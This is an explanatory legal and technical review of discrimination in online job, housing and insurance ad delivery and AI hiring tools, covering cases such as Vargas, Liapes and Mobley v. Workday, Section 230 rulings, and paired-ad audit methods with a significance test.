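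Title VII defines an employment agency as anyone "regularly undertaking with or without compensation to procure employees for an employer", or to find workers opportunities with one. Datta and colleagues thought Google was unlikely to qualify, because specialised services such as LinkedIn and Monster.com exist for that purpose. They give this point only a few sentences and weaken it in a footnote, where they observe that courts and the EEOC eventually barred newspapers from running separate columns for men and women, although Title VII doesn't mention newspapers.

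The gap is awkward for employers because the prohibition binds them, but they cannot control which users a platform selects. Datta and colleagues suggest that platforms should give employers a way to reach a diverse audience, and that lawmakers should reconsider whether Title VII's list is still adequate.

State law offers one way around the list. California, New York and Pennsylvania forbid any person to aid or abet a discriminatory employment practice, and Datta and colleagues note that Google could be liable if employers used its services to target ads by gender. Pittsburgh's commission had used a similar clause in a city ordinance against the *Pittsburgh Press*. But an aiding claim requires that someone else discriminated, so it fits best when the employer chose to target men. Section 230 also gives the platform the most protection in that case. If the employer targeted everyone and the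 platform produced the skew, a plaintiff would first have to show that the employer broke the law without knowing it.

### Real Women in Trucking v. Meta

In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking, an organisation of women truck drivers, filed a charge with the EEOC. A charge is a formal complaint that asks the agency to investigate and preserves the right to sue. The organisation's lawyers, Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, alleged that Meta had discriminated by sex and age in delivering job ads on Facebook since the start of 2020. By then Facebook had agreed to stop employers from selecting audiences by sex or age, so most job ads on Facebook had to start with an audience of adults of every sex and age. This made it easier to attribute a skew in who saw an ad to delivery. Google adopted a similar ban in 2020.

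The evidence came from Facebook's public Ad Library. Facebook normally publishes the age and sex of an ad's audience only for ads about politics or social issues, but it had classified some job ads that way. The lawyers found more than 75 of them. Their examples include:

- an ad for truck drivers around Durham and Raleigh, North Carolina, whose audience was 94% men and 5% women
- an ad for a fleet mechanic in Chicago, whose audience was over 99% men
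- an ad for hospitality and food service jobs at a health care facility, whose audience was 83% women

For comparison, women made up 54% of the Facebook users interested in job hunting. People aged 55 and over made up 28% of those users, but only 11% of the truck driver ad's audience.

These were real employers' ads, so they are closer to the harm that Title VII addresses than AdFisher's browsers are. They are weaker proof of cause, because nobody assigned anything at random and the ads were only those that Facebook had filed under politics or social issues. The comparison group was Facebook's job hunters in general, who may differ from the people online in Durham when the ad ran. Higher bids from other advertisers could also have contributed to the figures. To partly make up for these weaknesses, the charge cites a help page that listed "your age, your gender" among the factors Facebook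 could use to choose ads. The charge also notes that Facebook holds audience figures for all its job ads and could give them to the EEOC.

The charge argues that Facebook is an employment agency, which would bring Meta under Title VII. It relies on *Morrow v. Mississippi Publishers* (1972), in which a federal trial court held that a newspaper could be liable as an employment agency if it actively sorted job ads by sex. Under the EEOC's manual, a newspaper is not an employment agency if it "doesn't exercise control, or actively classify advertisements". A platform that decides which users receive each job ad exercises a good deal of control. The argument is more serious than Datta and colleagues' brief treatment suggests, though it rests on one old trial court ruling and agency guidance. The charge also alleges that Facebook aids employers' violations under state and local laws.

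Meta called fairness in ads "an industry-wide challenge" and said it was working on it with civil rights groups, academics and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022). The charge was still pending in December 2023, when lawyers from the AARP Foundation (2023), which represents older people, joined it.

### Mobley v. Workday

A case about hiring software has since opened another route to liability under Title VII. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

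Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Lin ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent, because employers had handed it part of their traditional job of accepting and rejecting applicants. According to Chang, she distinguished software that "participat[es] in the decisionmaking process" from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead.

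Chang argues that the theory can survive the EEOC's January 2025 withdrawal of its guidance on AI in hiring, because "agent" is an old common-law term that courts can interpret without the EEOC's help. At common law, an agent acts on someone's behalf, with the consent of both and subject to that person's control. Control is hard to establish when the employer cannot inspect the software. Chang answers that the employer still has a right of control, since it can reconfigure the product, override a decision or end the contract.

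An ad platform only partly fits this theory. Employers have always decided where to advertise their vacancies, and they now leave much of that decision to Meta or Google. A woman who never sees an ad may lose her chance at the job, just like an applicant whom software rejects. But she can still hear of the job elsewhere and apply, and an advertiser has less control over the platform than Workday's customers have over its software. The advertiser can stop a campaign but cannot overrule the choice to show an ad to one user rather than another. The wording of section 704(b) is another obstacle, because the advertised job would not be with Meta even if Meta were the trucking company's agent. Lin rejected the employment agency theory because Workday did not find candidates for employers. That reasoning may help the truckers more than the agent theory, since the purpose of a job ad on Facebook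 is to find candidates.

California has moved closer to covering ad delivery. Its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define an agent as someone who acts for an employer to exercise "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. *California Modifies Employment Discrimination Regulations to Include Automated-Decision Systems* (Roberts, 2025) lists directing job ads to targeted groups among the functions that the rules treat as automated decisions. Covered organisations must also keep their automated-decision data for at least four years, according to *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (California Civil Rights Department, 2025). Those records could give plaintiffs evidence that an outside audit cannot obtain.

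The Workday case has grown, but no court has decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over forty to join a nationwide age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 the company argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken the same position. The trial court disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately.

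In June 2026 Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest additions to the suit (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but allowed a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability. She also held that California law can apply even when both the applicant and the job are outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Workday denies the claims and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. Meta and Google are also headquartered in California, so the same reasoning could let job seekers in other states invoke California law over the delivery of job ads.

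## Vargas and Liapes: suits over Facebook's targeting tools

The first suits against Facebook over discriminatory ads concerned targeting, because anyone with an advertiser's account could see which groups the menus let advertisers include or exclude. In October 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, bought an ad aimed at people looking for a home. They excluded users with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "Ethnic Affinity", and Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes later.

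Steve Satterfield, a policy manager at Facebook, replied that ethnic affinity was not the same as race, because the company inferred it from the pages and posts a user had liked. He added that advertisers had ordinary reasons to exclude a group, such as comparing a campaign in English with one in Spanish.

ProPublica's journalists showed that Facebook offered ethnic exclusions for an audience of house hunters and that its review did not stop an advertiser from using them. They did not measure who saw the ad, which, as ProPublica later clarified, did not offer a home. ProPublica contrasted Facebook's review with that of the *New York Times*, which used software to flag phrases such as "near churches" in housing ads for staff to review. Facebook had an easier task than the *Times* or Craigslist, because it could check which boxes an advertiser had ticked without interpreting any text.

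In November 2016 Facebook said it would no longer let advertisers use ethnicity to target or hide housing, job and credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). ProPublica (2017) reported that HUD began examining the company's practices after the article appeared. Civil rights groups, a union, workers and consumers also brought five lawsuits and charges between November 2016 and September 2018.

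### The settlements of March 2019

Facebook settled all five in March 2019, for a total of nearly $5 million according to Axios' *ACLU reaches settlement with Facebook over discriminatory ads* (2019). The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) sets out the new rules for housing, job and credit ads, which advertisers would have to create in a separate portal:

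- Advertisers could not select users by age, sex or "multicultural affinity", or by interests that appeared related to a protected characteristic.
- They could not target by zip code, and any area they drew around a town or an address had to extend at least 15 miles.
- Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool, which finds users who resemble a list of people the advertiser uploads, could no longer consider age, sex, religious views, zip code or membership of Facebook groups.

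National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019) gave the fair housing groups $1.95 million, plus $500,000 in advertising credit. Facebook denied any wrongdoing but agreed to build a page where anyone could search current housing ads, including ads that weren't targeted at them, much as a woman reading the *Pittsburgh Press* could look at the job ads in the men's column.

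The contract did not change how Facebook delivered ads. Facebook promised to study how the revised Lookalike tool affected delivery by gender, to work with outside researchers on unintended bias in its algorithms, and to consider any feasible reforms. The fair housing groups could place test ads to check compliance, but they had to keep those ads from reaching users, for example by cancelling them before the publication date. Their tests could therefore confirm that Facebook had removed a targeting menu, but not show who would have received an ad. The government's separate housing case, settled in 2022, addressed delivery directly.

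The contract still allowed the revised Lookalike tool to consider users' country, region, profession, field of study and most of their behaviour on the platform, including the ads, apps and pages they had interacted with.

### An audit of the replacement tool

Facebook called the revised tool Special Ad Audiences and kept the original for other kinds of ads, so researchers could compare the two. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared them in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, within weeks of the September deadline for the change.

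The researchers used New York voter records to make seven lists of 10,000 people, ranging from all women to all men. Facebook built two audiences from each list, one with the old tool and one with the new, each of about 2.3 million Americans. The researchers showed both audiences the same ad for Google's search engine. They could not use a job ad, because Facebook would have recognised it and blocked the old tool.

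When the list contained only women, the old tool's audience was 96.1% female and the new tool's was 91.2%. When it contained only men, the old tool's audience was over 99% male and the new tool's was over 95%. The new tool did not have access to the users' sex, but people who resemble a list of women in the pages they like and the apps they use are mostly women.

Some of the skew came from outside the targeting tools. Under the old tool, a list that was half male led to an audience about 70% male, which the researchers attributed to ad delivery or to competition from other advertisers. Those factors should affect both tools alike, so they do not explain why the two gave such similar results.

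Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, so the team measured it indirectly, using voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. The researchers uploaded a starting list of 10,000 Black voters and set aside two reference lists, one of 900,000 Black voters and one of 900,000 white voters. Facebook tells advertisers roughly how many people they can reach each day, and this number falls when an advertiser excludes a list. Suppose Facebook can reach 81,000 people on the white reference list, and excluding that list cuts an audience's reach from 397,000 to 360,000. The audience must have contained about 37,000 of those 81,000 people, or 46%.

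By this method, the new tool's audience included 62% of the reachable Black reference list and 12% of the white one. The old tool's figures were 61% and 16%. When the starting list was made up of white voters, the new tool's audience included 36% of the white reference list and 10% of the Black one. The researchers called these results suggestive rather than conclusive, because most people in the audiences were on neither reference list. A separate audit, *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, also found that both tools reproduced the racial make-up of the advertiser's list. The effect was stronger when the people on the list had racially stereotypical names or ZIP codes.

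Sapiezynski and colleagues also imitated an employer that wants recruits like its current staff. They generated possible email addresses for Facebook employees and gave them to the new tool, and Facebook matched 11,000 of the addresses to users. When they showed a generic job ad to the resulting audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. The test covered only one employer, whose staff is largely male, but an employer using the tool in good faith could easily have done the same thing.

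The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, which restricted the information the tool used, not the audience it produced. Removing the sex field makes a disparate treatment claim harder to bring, but it does little to answer a disparate impact claim, because the same women may still not see the ad.

### Vargas: a search for a flat in Manhattan

The settlements did not stop other users from suing over the old tools. Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, looked for housing in Manhattan from August 2018 to April 2019. According to the complaint that she and other users filed, her searches on Facebook Marketplace returned no ads for homes there. In early 2019 she sat beside a white friend while both ran the same search. The friend received more ads, for places Vargas would have preferred but was not shown.

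Facebook asked the court to end the case early by filing a motion to dismiss, which a court decides as if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. Judge William Orrick granted the motion in 2021. He thought the plaintiffs had only assumed that unidentified advertisers had excluded them. MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Discrimination Claims Over Former Ad-Targeting Options* reports that he also considered the tools neutral, since Facebook did not require advertisers to use them and had designed them for many kinds of business.

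In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges disagreed with Orrick. They began with standing, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered an injury the court can recognise. They held that Vargas had alleged such an injury by claiming she had lost truthful information about housing and the chance to pursue it. Orrick had faulted her for not naming the ads she missed. The majority answered that her whole complaint was that Facebook had hidden those ads, and that no precedent required her to identify ads she could not see.

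Marketplace contained both paid ads and free listings, and the targeting tools did not apply to the free listings. Vargas did not say whether the extra results her friend saw were paid ads. The majority found it plausible that at least one was, given how much paid advertising Facebook carried. If she could not prove this later, she would lose on the merits.

Judge Owens dissented on this point. He noted that Facebook labels paid ads "Sponsored", so users can tell them apart. He also thought the plaintiffs had not ruled out the simpler explanation that no suitable homes were available or advertised. His criticism would be hard to answer at a trial, because the side-by-side search resembles an audit with a single pair of users, and two real accounts differ in browsing history, friends and much else besides ethnicity. The search could make discrimination plausible without showing what caused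 the difference in results.

The majority then considered Section 230. Facebook had created the categories, decided which users belonged in each, and given housing advertisers menus and buttons for excluding them. On those facts, the judges held, the plaintiffs were suing Facebook as a "co-developer" of content, because it had contributed materially to the alleged illegality. Facebook tried to distinguish its tools from those of Roommates.com in three ways:

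| Facebook's argument | The majority's answer |
|---|---|
| Roommates.com made users state protected characteristics, while Facebook did not ask about most of them | Facebook did require age and gender, and it inferred the rest from users' activity, even when they had not meant to reveal it |
| Advertisers did not have to exclude anyone | Users of Roommates.com could also choose a non-discriminatory answer, such as "straight or gay" |
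| The tools were open to every advertiser and often had lawful uses | Facebook promoted them specifically to housing advertisers, with "success stories" from a developer and an estate agency, among others |

The last answer is the most persuasive because it depends on what Facebook knew about a regulated group of customers. The second is weaker because Roommates.com required every user to answer a question about a protected characteristic, while a landlord could advertise on Facebook without using the exclusion menu.

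The ruling concerns the menus more than the delivery system. The judges mentioned an "ad-delivery algorithm" in discussing Vargas's injury, but their reasons for denying Section 230 protection all involved categories that advertisers could select. They also did not decide whether hiding an ad violates the Fair Housing Act, though Facebook had raised that question too. According to the Northern District of California's 2021 order, Facebook argued that the plaintiffs had no valid claim under federal, California or New York law.

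The decision is unpublished, so later courts do not have to follow it. In October 2023 the panel refused to rehear the case, and no judge asked for a vote on whether the full court should. The case went back to the trial court, where the plaintiffs still had to prove that an advertiser had used the tools to keep an ad from them.

### Liapes: insurance ads and the Unruh Act

The 2019 rules covered only ads for housing, jobs and credit, not life or car insurance. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman without life insurance, wanted to see ads for both kinds of insurance on Facebook. In 2020 she brought a class action under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which entitles everyone to full and equal services from businesses of every kind. She alleged that one insurer's ad went only to people aged 25 to 45, another's only to men aged 30 to 64 and a third's only to men aged 30 to 49.

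The Unruh Act fits a claim against a platform because Facebook is a business and its users are among the people it serves. But the Act generally requires proof of intentional discrimination, not just disparate impact. The trial court dismissed the case for that reason, describing Facebook's tools as neutral because the default audience was all adults. It also found the claims barred by Section 230.

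In September 2023 three appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision in the California Court of Appeal's *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). They considered three parts of Facebook's system:

| Part of the system | What the advertiser did | What Facebook did, according to Liapes |
|---|---|---|
| Audience Selection | Kept or changed the default age range and genders | Supplied the menus, encouraged advertisers to narrow their audience, and sent the ad accordingly |
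| Lookalike Audiences | Uploaded a list of customers | Used age and gender to find similar people |
| Ad delivery | Possibly nothing that limited age or gender | Relied heavily on age and gender to decide who in the audience saw the ad |

The judges reasoned that a system that sorts people by age and gender is not neutral on its face, so Liapes was alleging intentional discrimination. A profit motive is no defence under the Act, and California's Supreme Court had already ruled against a car wash that gave women a discount.

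For Audience Selection, the judges pointed to Facebook's training material, which advised a business with mostly female customers that it might "reach women and exclude men". Facebook also kept the power to reject an ad with such limits. For delivery, they relied on the allegation that Facebook used age and gender even when the advertiser had not asked it to. Liapes had cited one study that found a gender skew despite neutral targeting, and another, of more than 100,000 ads, that found that credit ads went more often to men. The judges said that evidence of a disparate effect can help prove intent but cannot establish an Unruh Act claim on its own.

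The delivery claim therefore depends on whether the algorithm uses a person's recorded gender. If it uses only browsing history, Facebook can again argue that the Act does not apply. A tool like Special Ad Audiences could pass this test even with a skew of over 90%.

Liapes also accused Facebook of aiding and abetting the insurers, which required her to allege that Facebook knew of their discrimination and gave substantial help. The judges found both allegations sufficient because Facebook allegedly knew which advertisers sold insurance, approved ads with age and gender limits, and then applied those limits. They did not decide whether she also had to show that Facebook specifically intended to help the insurers discriminate, since she had alleged that too.

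On Section 230, the *Liapes* court followed *Vargas* and *Roommates.com*. It reasoned that Facebook had helped develop the allegedly unlawful content by requiring users to disclose their age and gender and requiring advertisers to set those parameters. The court thought that Lookalike Audiences and the delivery algorithm "underscore its role as a content developer", since Facebook used both to choose who received ads. The ruling is one of the few to apply the material contribution test to ad delivery, and it supports Datta and colleagues' view that a platform can lose Section 230 protection when it divides an audience on its own initiative.

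Both appeal courts decided only whether the cases could continue, not whether Facebook had discriminated. They assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as the law requires at that stage. In *Liapes*, Facebook said that insurers might have run parallel ads for women and older people, that its policies forbade discrimination and that Liapes had taken the training material out of context. The judges told Facebook to develop those arguments later in the litigation. According to Outten & Golden (2024), one of the firms representing Liapes, the California Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in January 2024, which left her free to pursue the case on its merits.

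### When the advertiser chooses

Datta and colleagues had expected Section 230 to protect Google when an advertiser picked men from an optional menu. The courts in *Vargas* and *Liapes* declined to give Facebook that protection on similar facts. The decisions only partly conflict with what Datta and colleagues expected, because the plaintiffs also alleged that Facebook had inferred users' characteristics, promoted the tools to housing companies and urged advertisers to narrow their audiences. A platform that did none of this would have a better claim to protection. *Liapes* is a published decision that binds California's trial courts, but federal courts do not have to follow its reading of Section 230.

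Defenders of targeting argue that the tools are neutral because businesses of all kinds use them, mostly for harmless purposes. A bridal shop may want to advertise to women, for example, and a barber to men with beards. Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, warned that the ruling in *Liapes* could make every ad network liable for targeting by age or gender. He accused the court of confusing the publication of an ad with the sale of a product, and pointed out that life insurers routinely charge different prices by age and gender. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE, 2023) similarly urged the state's Supreme Court to take the case, calling the plaintiff's argument a "boundless theory of liability".

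The *Vargas* ruling is defensible for housing because the Fair Housing Act specifically covers housing ads. A platform can remove the gender menu for landlords and keep it for bridal shops, as Facebook did after 2019. But the law firm Pillsbury thought the decision made Section 230 less predictable and could discourage new uses of algorithms. In *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, Goldman said that the word "co-developer" opened "a Pandora's box".

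The objection has more force against *Liapes*, because the Unruh Act covers almost every business. The court said a strong public policy can justify treating age groups differently, and gave the example of better savings rates for older people. Facebook had not offered any such justification, so the court did not need to decide which kinds of targeting are reasonable. Pricing by age does not in itself justify hiding an insurer's ads from a 48-year-old woman. But the court gave no rule that would clearly protect the bridal shop.

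### Scam ads, AI-written copy and amplification

Two rulings on the same day in March 2026 suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which part of Meta's system a plaintiff challenges. Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco decided both cases, which concerned fraudulent investment ads on Meta's platforms. The scammers behind the ads pushed up the price of Chinese penny stocks and then sold their own shares.

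In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money after seeing the ads objected to the tools that helped make them. One tool, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write text and alter images. Tushnet describes a Reuters journalist's test of it in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*. The journalist asked for an ad about earning 10% a week, and the tool added lines including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg held that Meta could not use Section 230 to have the case dismissed, because it had allegedly written some of the false statements itself.

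The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were people whose likenesses scammers had used in fake endorsements. They objected that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230, reasoning that the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements and that Meta's tools for distributing the ads were "content neutral". Law360's *Suddeth et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* described the dismissal as "for now".

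The *Suddeth* ruling could help a platform in a discrimination case, since ad delivery also distributes what someone else wrote. But a fraudulent ad is unlawful because of its content, however widely it is distributed, whereas when a neutral housing ad reaches only white users, the alleged illegality lies in the distribution. *Suddeth* and *Liapes* can both be right if the test is whether the platform contributed to the illegality. A court that instead treats every decision about distribution as publishing would protect the platform in both cases.

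The *Bouck* investors also brought an Unruh Act claim, alleging that Meta had shown them ads featuring people of their own race or national origin. Seeborg rejected it because they had received the ads, whereas Liapes had missed out on ads. He refused to read *Liapes* as "a general prohibition on targeting based on protected characteristics" (quoted in Goldman, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). This limits *Liapes* only slightly, since an ad aimed at one group usually excludes another.

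The investors had succeeded at first, but in June 2026 Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because a federal statute bars certain state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors had argued that Meta helped write the ads, which made their case about Meta's own false statements. Plaintiffs in discrimination cases could face a similar difficulty, since getting past Section 230 would help them little if no anti-discrimination law covers what the platform did.

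Higher courts have not settled the question either. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred every claim except the contract claims in another suit over scam ads. Two women have asked the full court to reconsider their claim that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages during the violence against Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar. Meta replied that the court's reading of Section 230 needs no revision, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

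### No immediate appeal

A platform that loses a Section 230 argument at the start of a case would like to appeal before it has to hand over internal documents. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that platforms have no automatic right to do so. The case combines thousands of suits alleging that social media harms young users. A party can usually appeal only after a final judgment, with a narrow exception for rights that a trial would destroy, such as some forms of government immunity. The judges ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued, so an appeal at the end of the case is enough to protect that defence. A company can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early.

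The ruling matters for discrimination suits because internal documents may be the only way to learn whether a delivery algorithm uses a person's gender or only correlated behaviour. Liapes's claim about delivery depends on this, and an outside audit cannot easily establish it. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, writes in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that companies try hard to avoid disclosing such documents. It also notes that the Tenth Circuit has reached the same conclusion about appeals.

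Meta's best argument came from the text of Section 230, which provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law. The judges read this as a rule about which law prevails, and thought Congress might have repeated itself to make sure it covered every kind of suit. The digital rights group EFF called the result absurd and argued it defeats the statute's purpose of protecting online speech. Meta has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to EPIC.

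## Experiments that separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's

AdFisher recorded the ads that Google showed to simulated men and women, but the results could not show whether the advertiser, its rivals or Google's software had caused the difference between the two groups' ads. Auditors who buy their own ads know exactly what the advertiser asked for, which removes one of these unknowns. To separate the effect of the platform's software from that of rival advertisers, they also need a second ad for comparison.

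### One neutral ad and the price of reaching women

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the same Facebook ad for it in 191 countries and targeted all adults in each one. Facebook showed the ad 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, men received 45% more impressions than women.

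Women clicked on 0.167% of their impressions and men on 0.131%, which suggests that Facebook's system had not learned that women ignore such ads. Women's education and employment in each country also did not explain the gap between the numbers of women and men reached.

Lambrecht and Tucker therefore looked at prices. Facebook used to suggest a bid for each group of users, and its suggestions averaged about 5 cents more for women than for men, with the greatest difference between the ages of 25 and 44. At one online retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, so shops may have outbid the careers website for women.

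The researchers called this explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they could not observe the auctions. Despite the click rates, Facebook's predictions may have underestimated how often women would click. The women who saw the ad may also have been unusually likely to click. With only one ad, the researchers could not separate the effect of rival bids from that of the platform's predictions.

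### How a paired-ad audit works

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, solved much of this problem by running ads side by side. A *paired-ad audit* has four steps:

1. The auditor builds an audience of known composition, usually by uploading a list of people that the platform matches to its users.
2. The auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same audience, budget and bidding strategy. Only the content differs.
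3. The platform reports how many people saw each ad, broken down by sex, age or location.
4. The auditor compares the two audiences with each other.

Both ads are affected equally if more men happen to be online that afternoon or if shops are bidding heavily for women, so a difference between their audiences must come from how the platform treated their content.

Facebook's reports did not cover race, so the researchers inferred it from North Carolina's voter records and viewers' locations. They uploaded records for about 900,000 white voters from the Raleigh and Wilmington areas and a similar number of Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and other areas. They could then count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. They could not classify the roughly 10% of viewers who were outside these areas.

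This method could confuse race with geography, for example if people in Charlotte were more interested in renting. For housing ads, the team therefore repeated each test with a second list that reversed the areas. Ads for different kinds of housing reached audiences that ranged from 51% to over 72% Black. An ad that ran at the same time and only linked to Google also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, although the list was half white. This comparison suggests that the 51% audience was the unusual one, even though it was closer to an even split.

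The team also confirmed that an ad's budget affects who sees it. They ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50, and the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's account that women cost more to reach.

A paired-ad audit rules out rival bids as the whole explanation for a difference between the two ads' audiences, but rival bids can still magnify a difference in how the platform scores the ads. Suppose the platform values one ad at 8 cents and the other at 5 cents, for both men and women. Rivals bid more than 8 cents for 20% of men's slots and 30% of women's, and more than 5 cents for 40% of men's slots and 70% of women's. With equal numbers of slots for each sex, the first ad's audience is 47% female and the second's is 33% female, even though the platform made the same predictions for women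 as for men. The platform's scoring contributes to this result, but a plaintiff who alleged that the software treated women differently would be wrong about how it happened.

### Lumberjacks, cashiers and images nobody could see

Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job to the same North Carolina audience. They made five versions of each ad with different pictures, ran them for 24 hours and linked them to real job listings. In the most extreme cases:

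- ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male
- ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female
- ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black

These differences are far larger than those in the budget test, so competition is unlikely to account for most of them. Facebook could still have argued that the advertiser caused the skew by choosing the words and pictures, or that users caused it by clicking. The team tested the explanation based on clicks with ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics. After about six and a half hours, they swapped the two ads' pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women shown each ad had reversed, though neither sex's click rate had changed significantly.

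They then took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made them 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but software could still read the picture in the image file. Among all US users, the audience was about 58% male for the "male" pictures and 44% male for the "female" ones. These results did not differ significantly from those for the same pictures when visible.

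People could not have reacted differently to white squares that looked the same, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and used the result to choose an audience. This is good evidence that the platform made a choice of its own, which matters for the material contribution test under Section 230. The evidence does not show whether the software used people's recorded sex, as the delivery claim in *Liapes* requires.

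The study appeared about a week after the federal housing department accused Facebook of discrimination in ad delivery. Facebook had replied that the department had "no evidence" of this.

### Jobs with the same qualifications

Facebook could have defended the lumber result by saying that more men than women have experience in logging. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed an audit to address that defence. They paired jobs that require similar qualifications at employers whose workforces differ in gender balance. The two ads' audiences should contain about the same proportion of women if the platform delivers the ads according to qualifications, but different proportions if it reproduces existing patterns of employment.

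According to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), discrimination is harder to prove in job ads than in housing ads, because employment law allows a skew that results from legitimate qualifications. The article also describes any skew based on protected characteristics in housing ads as illegal, a claim that goes further than the court rulings do.

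Imana and colleagues rely on Title VII's exception for genuine occupational qualifications. The exception is narrow because it covers only jobs for which a person's sex is itself a requirement, and delivering pizza is not such a job. Qualifications matter more in a disparate impact claim. A court may ask how many women were qualified for the job, not just how many used the platform, and the defendant may try to justify a skew by arguing that it reflects the skills the job requires.

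In February 2021 the team ran three pairs of ads on Facebook and LinkedIn, each on three target audiences. The ads linked to real vacancies and used neutral pictures, such as a company logo. The table shows how many of the three runs had a statistically significant difference between the audiences who saw the two ads. The advertiser's objective was either "conversion", where the platform tries to find people likely to act on the ad, or "reach", where it tries to show the ad to as many people as possible.

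| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: over 50% of drivers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff | Netflix: 35% of technical staff | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewellery shops | 3 | 2 | 1 |

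On Facebook, the skew matched the existing workforces. Domino's ads went to a larger share of men than Instacart's did. This pair of driver jobs is the most persuasive of the three because the work is so similar, though the Domino's workforce figure comes from a British pay report and the ads ran in North Carolina. The sales pair is weaker because an employer could say that selling cars requires different knowledge from selling jewellery.

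The results for "reach" help to show who was responsible. An advertiser that chooses "conversion" asks for people who are likely to respond, so Facebook could say that it was only following instructions. An advertiser that chooses "reach" asks for as many viewers as possible, not for likely applicants or for men. The gaps were smaller under "reach" but remained significant in seven of nine runs.

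LinkedIn showed no consistent skew. The one significant difference was just above the threshold, and the researchers say it ran opposite to the direction they expected. But LinkedIn was harder to audit because it did not report viewers' sex. The team had to infer it from viewers' counties, using a list with men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. LinkedIn hid a county if two or fewer people there had seen the ad, so the researchers could not infer the sex of 31% to 44% of viewers in the runs for which they report this figure.

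### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

Two ads will rarely have exactly the same proportion of female viewers, even if the platform treats them alike. Auditors use a *two-proportion test* to check whether chance could easily explain the gap. Suppose each ad has 1,000 viewers, and women make up 55% of the first audience and 45% of the second. The formula is:

**z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

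Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers, and p is the proportion of women in the combined audience, 50%. The denominator is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.002), or about 0.0224. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by 0.0224 gives a z of about 4.5. Imana and colleagues treated anything above 1.96 as significant in their job audit. If the platform delivered both ads in the same way, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one test in 100,000.

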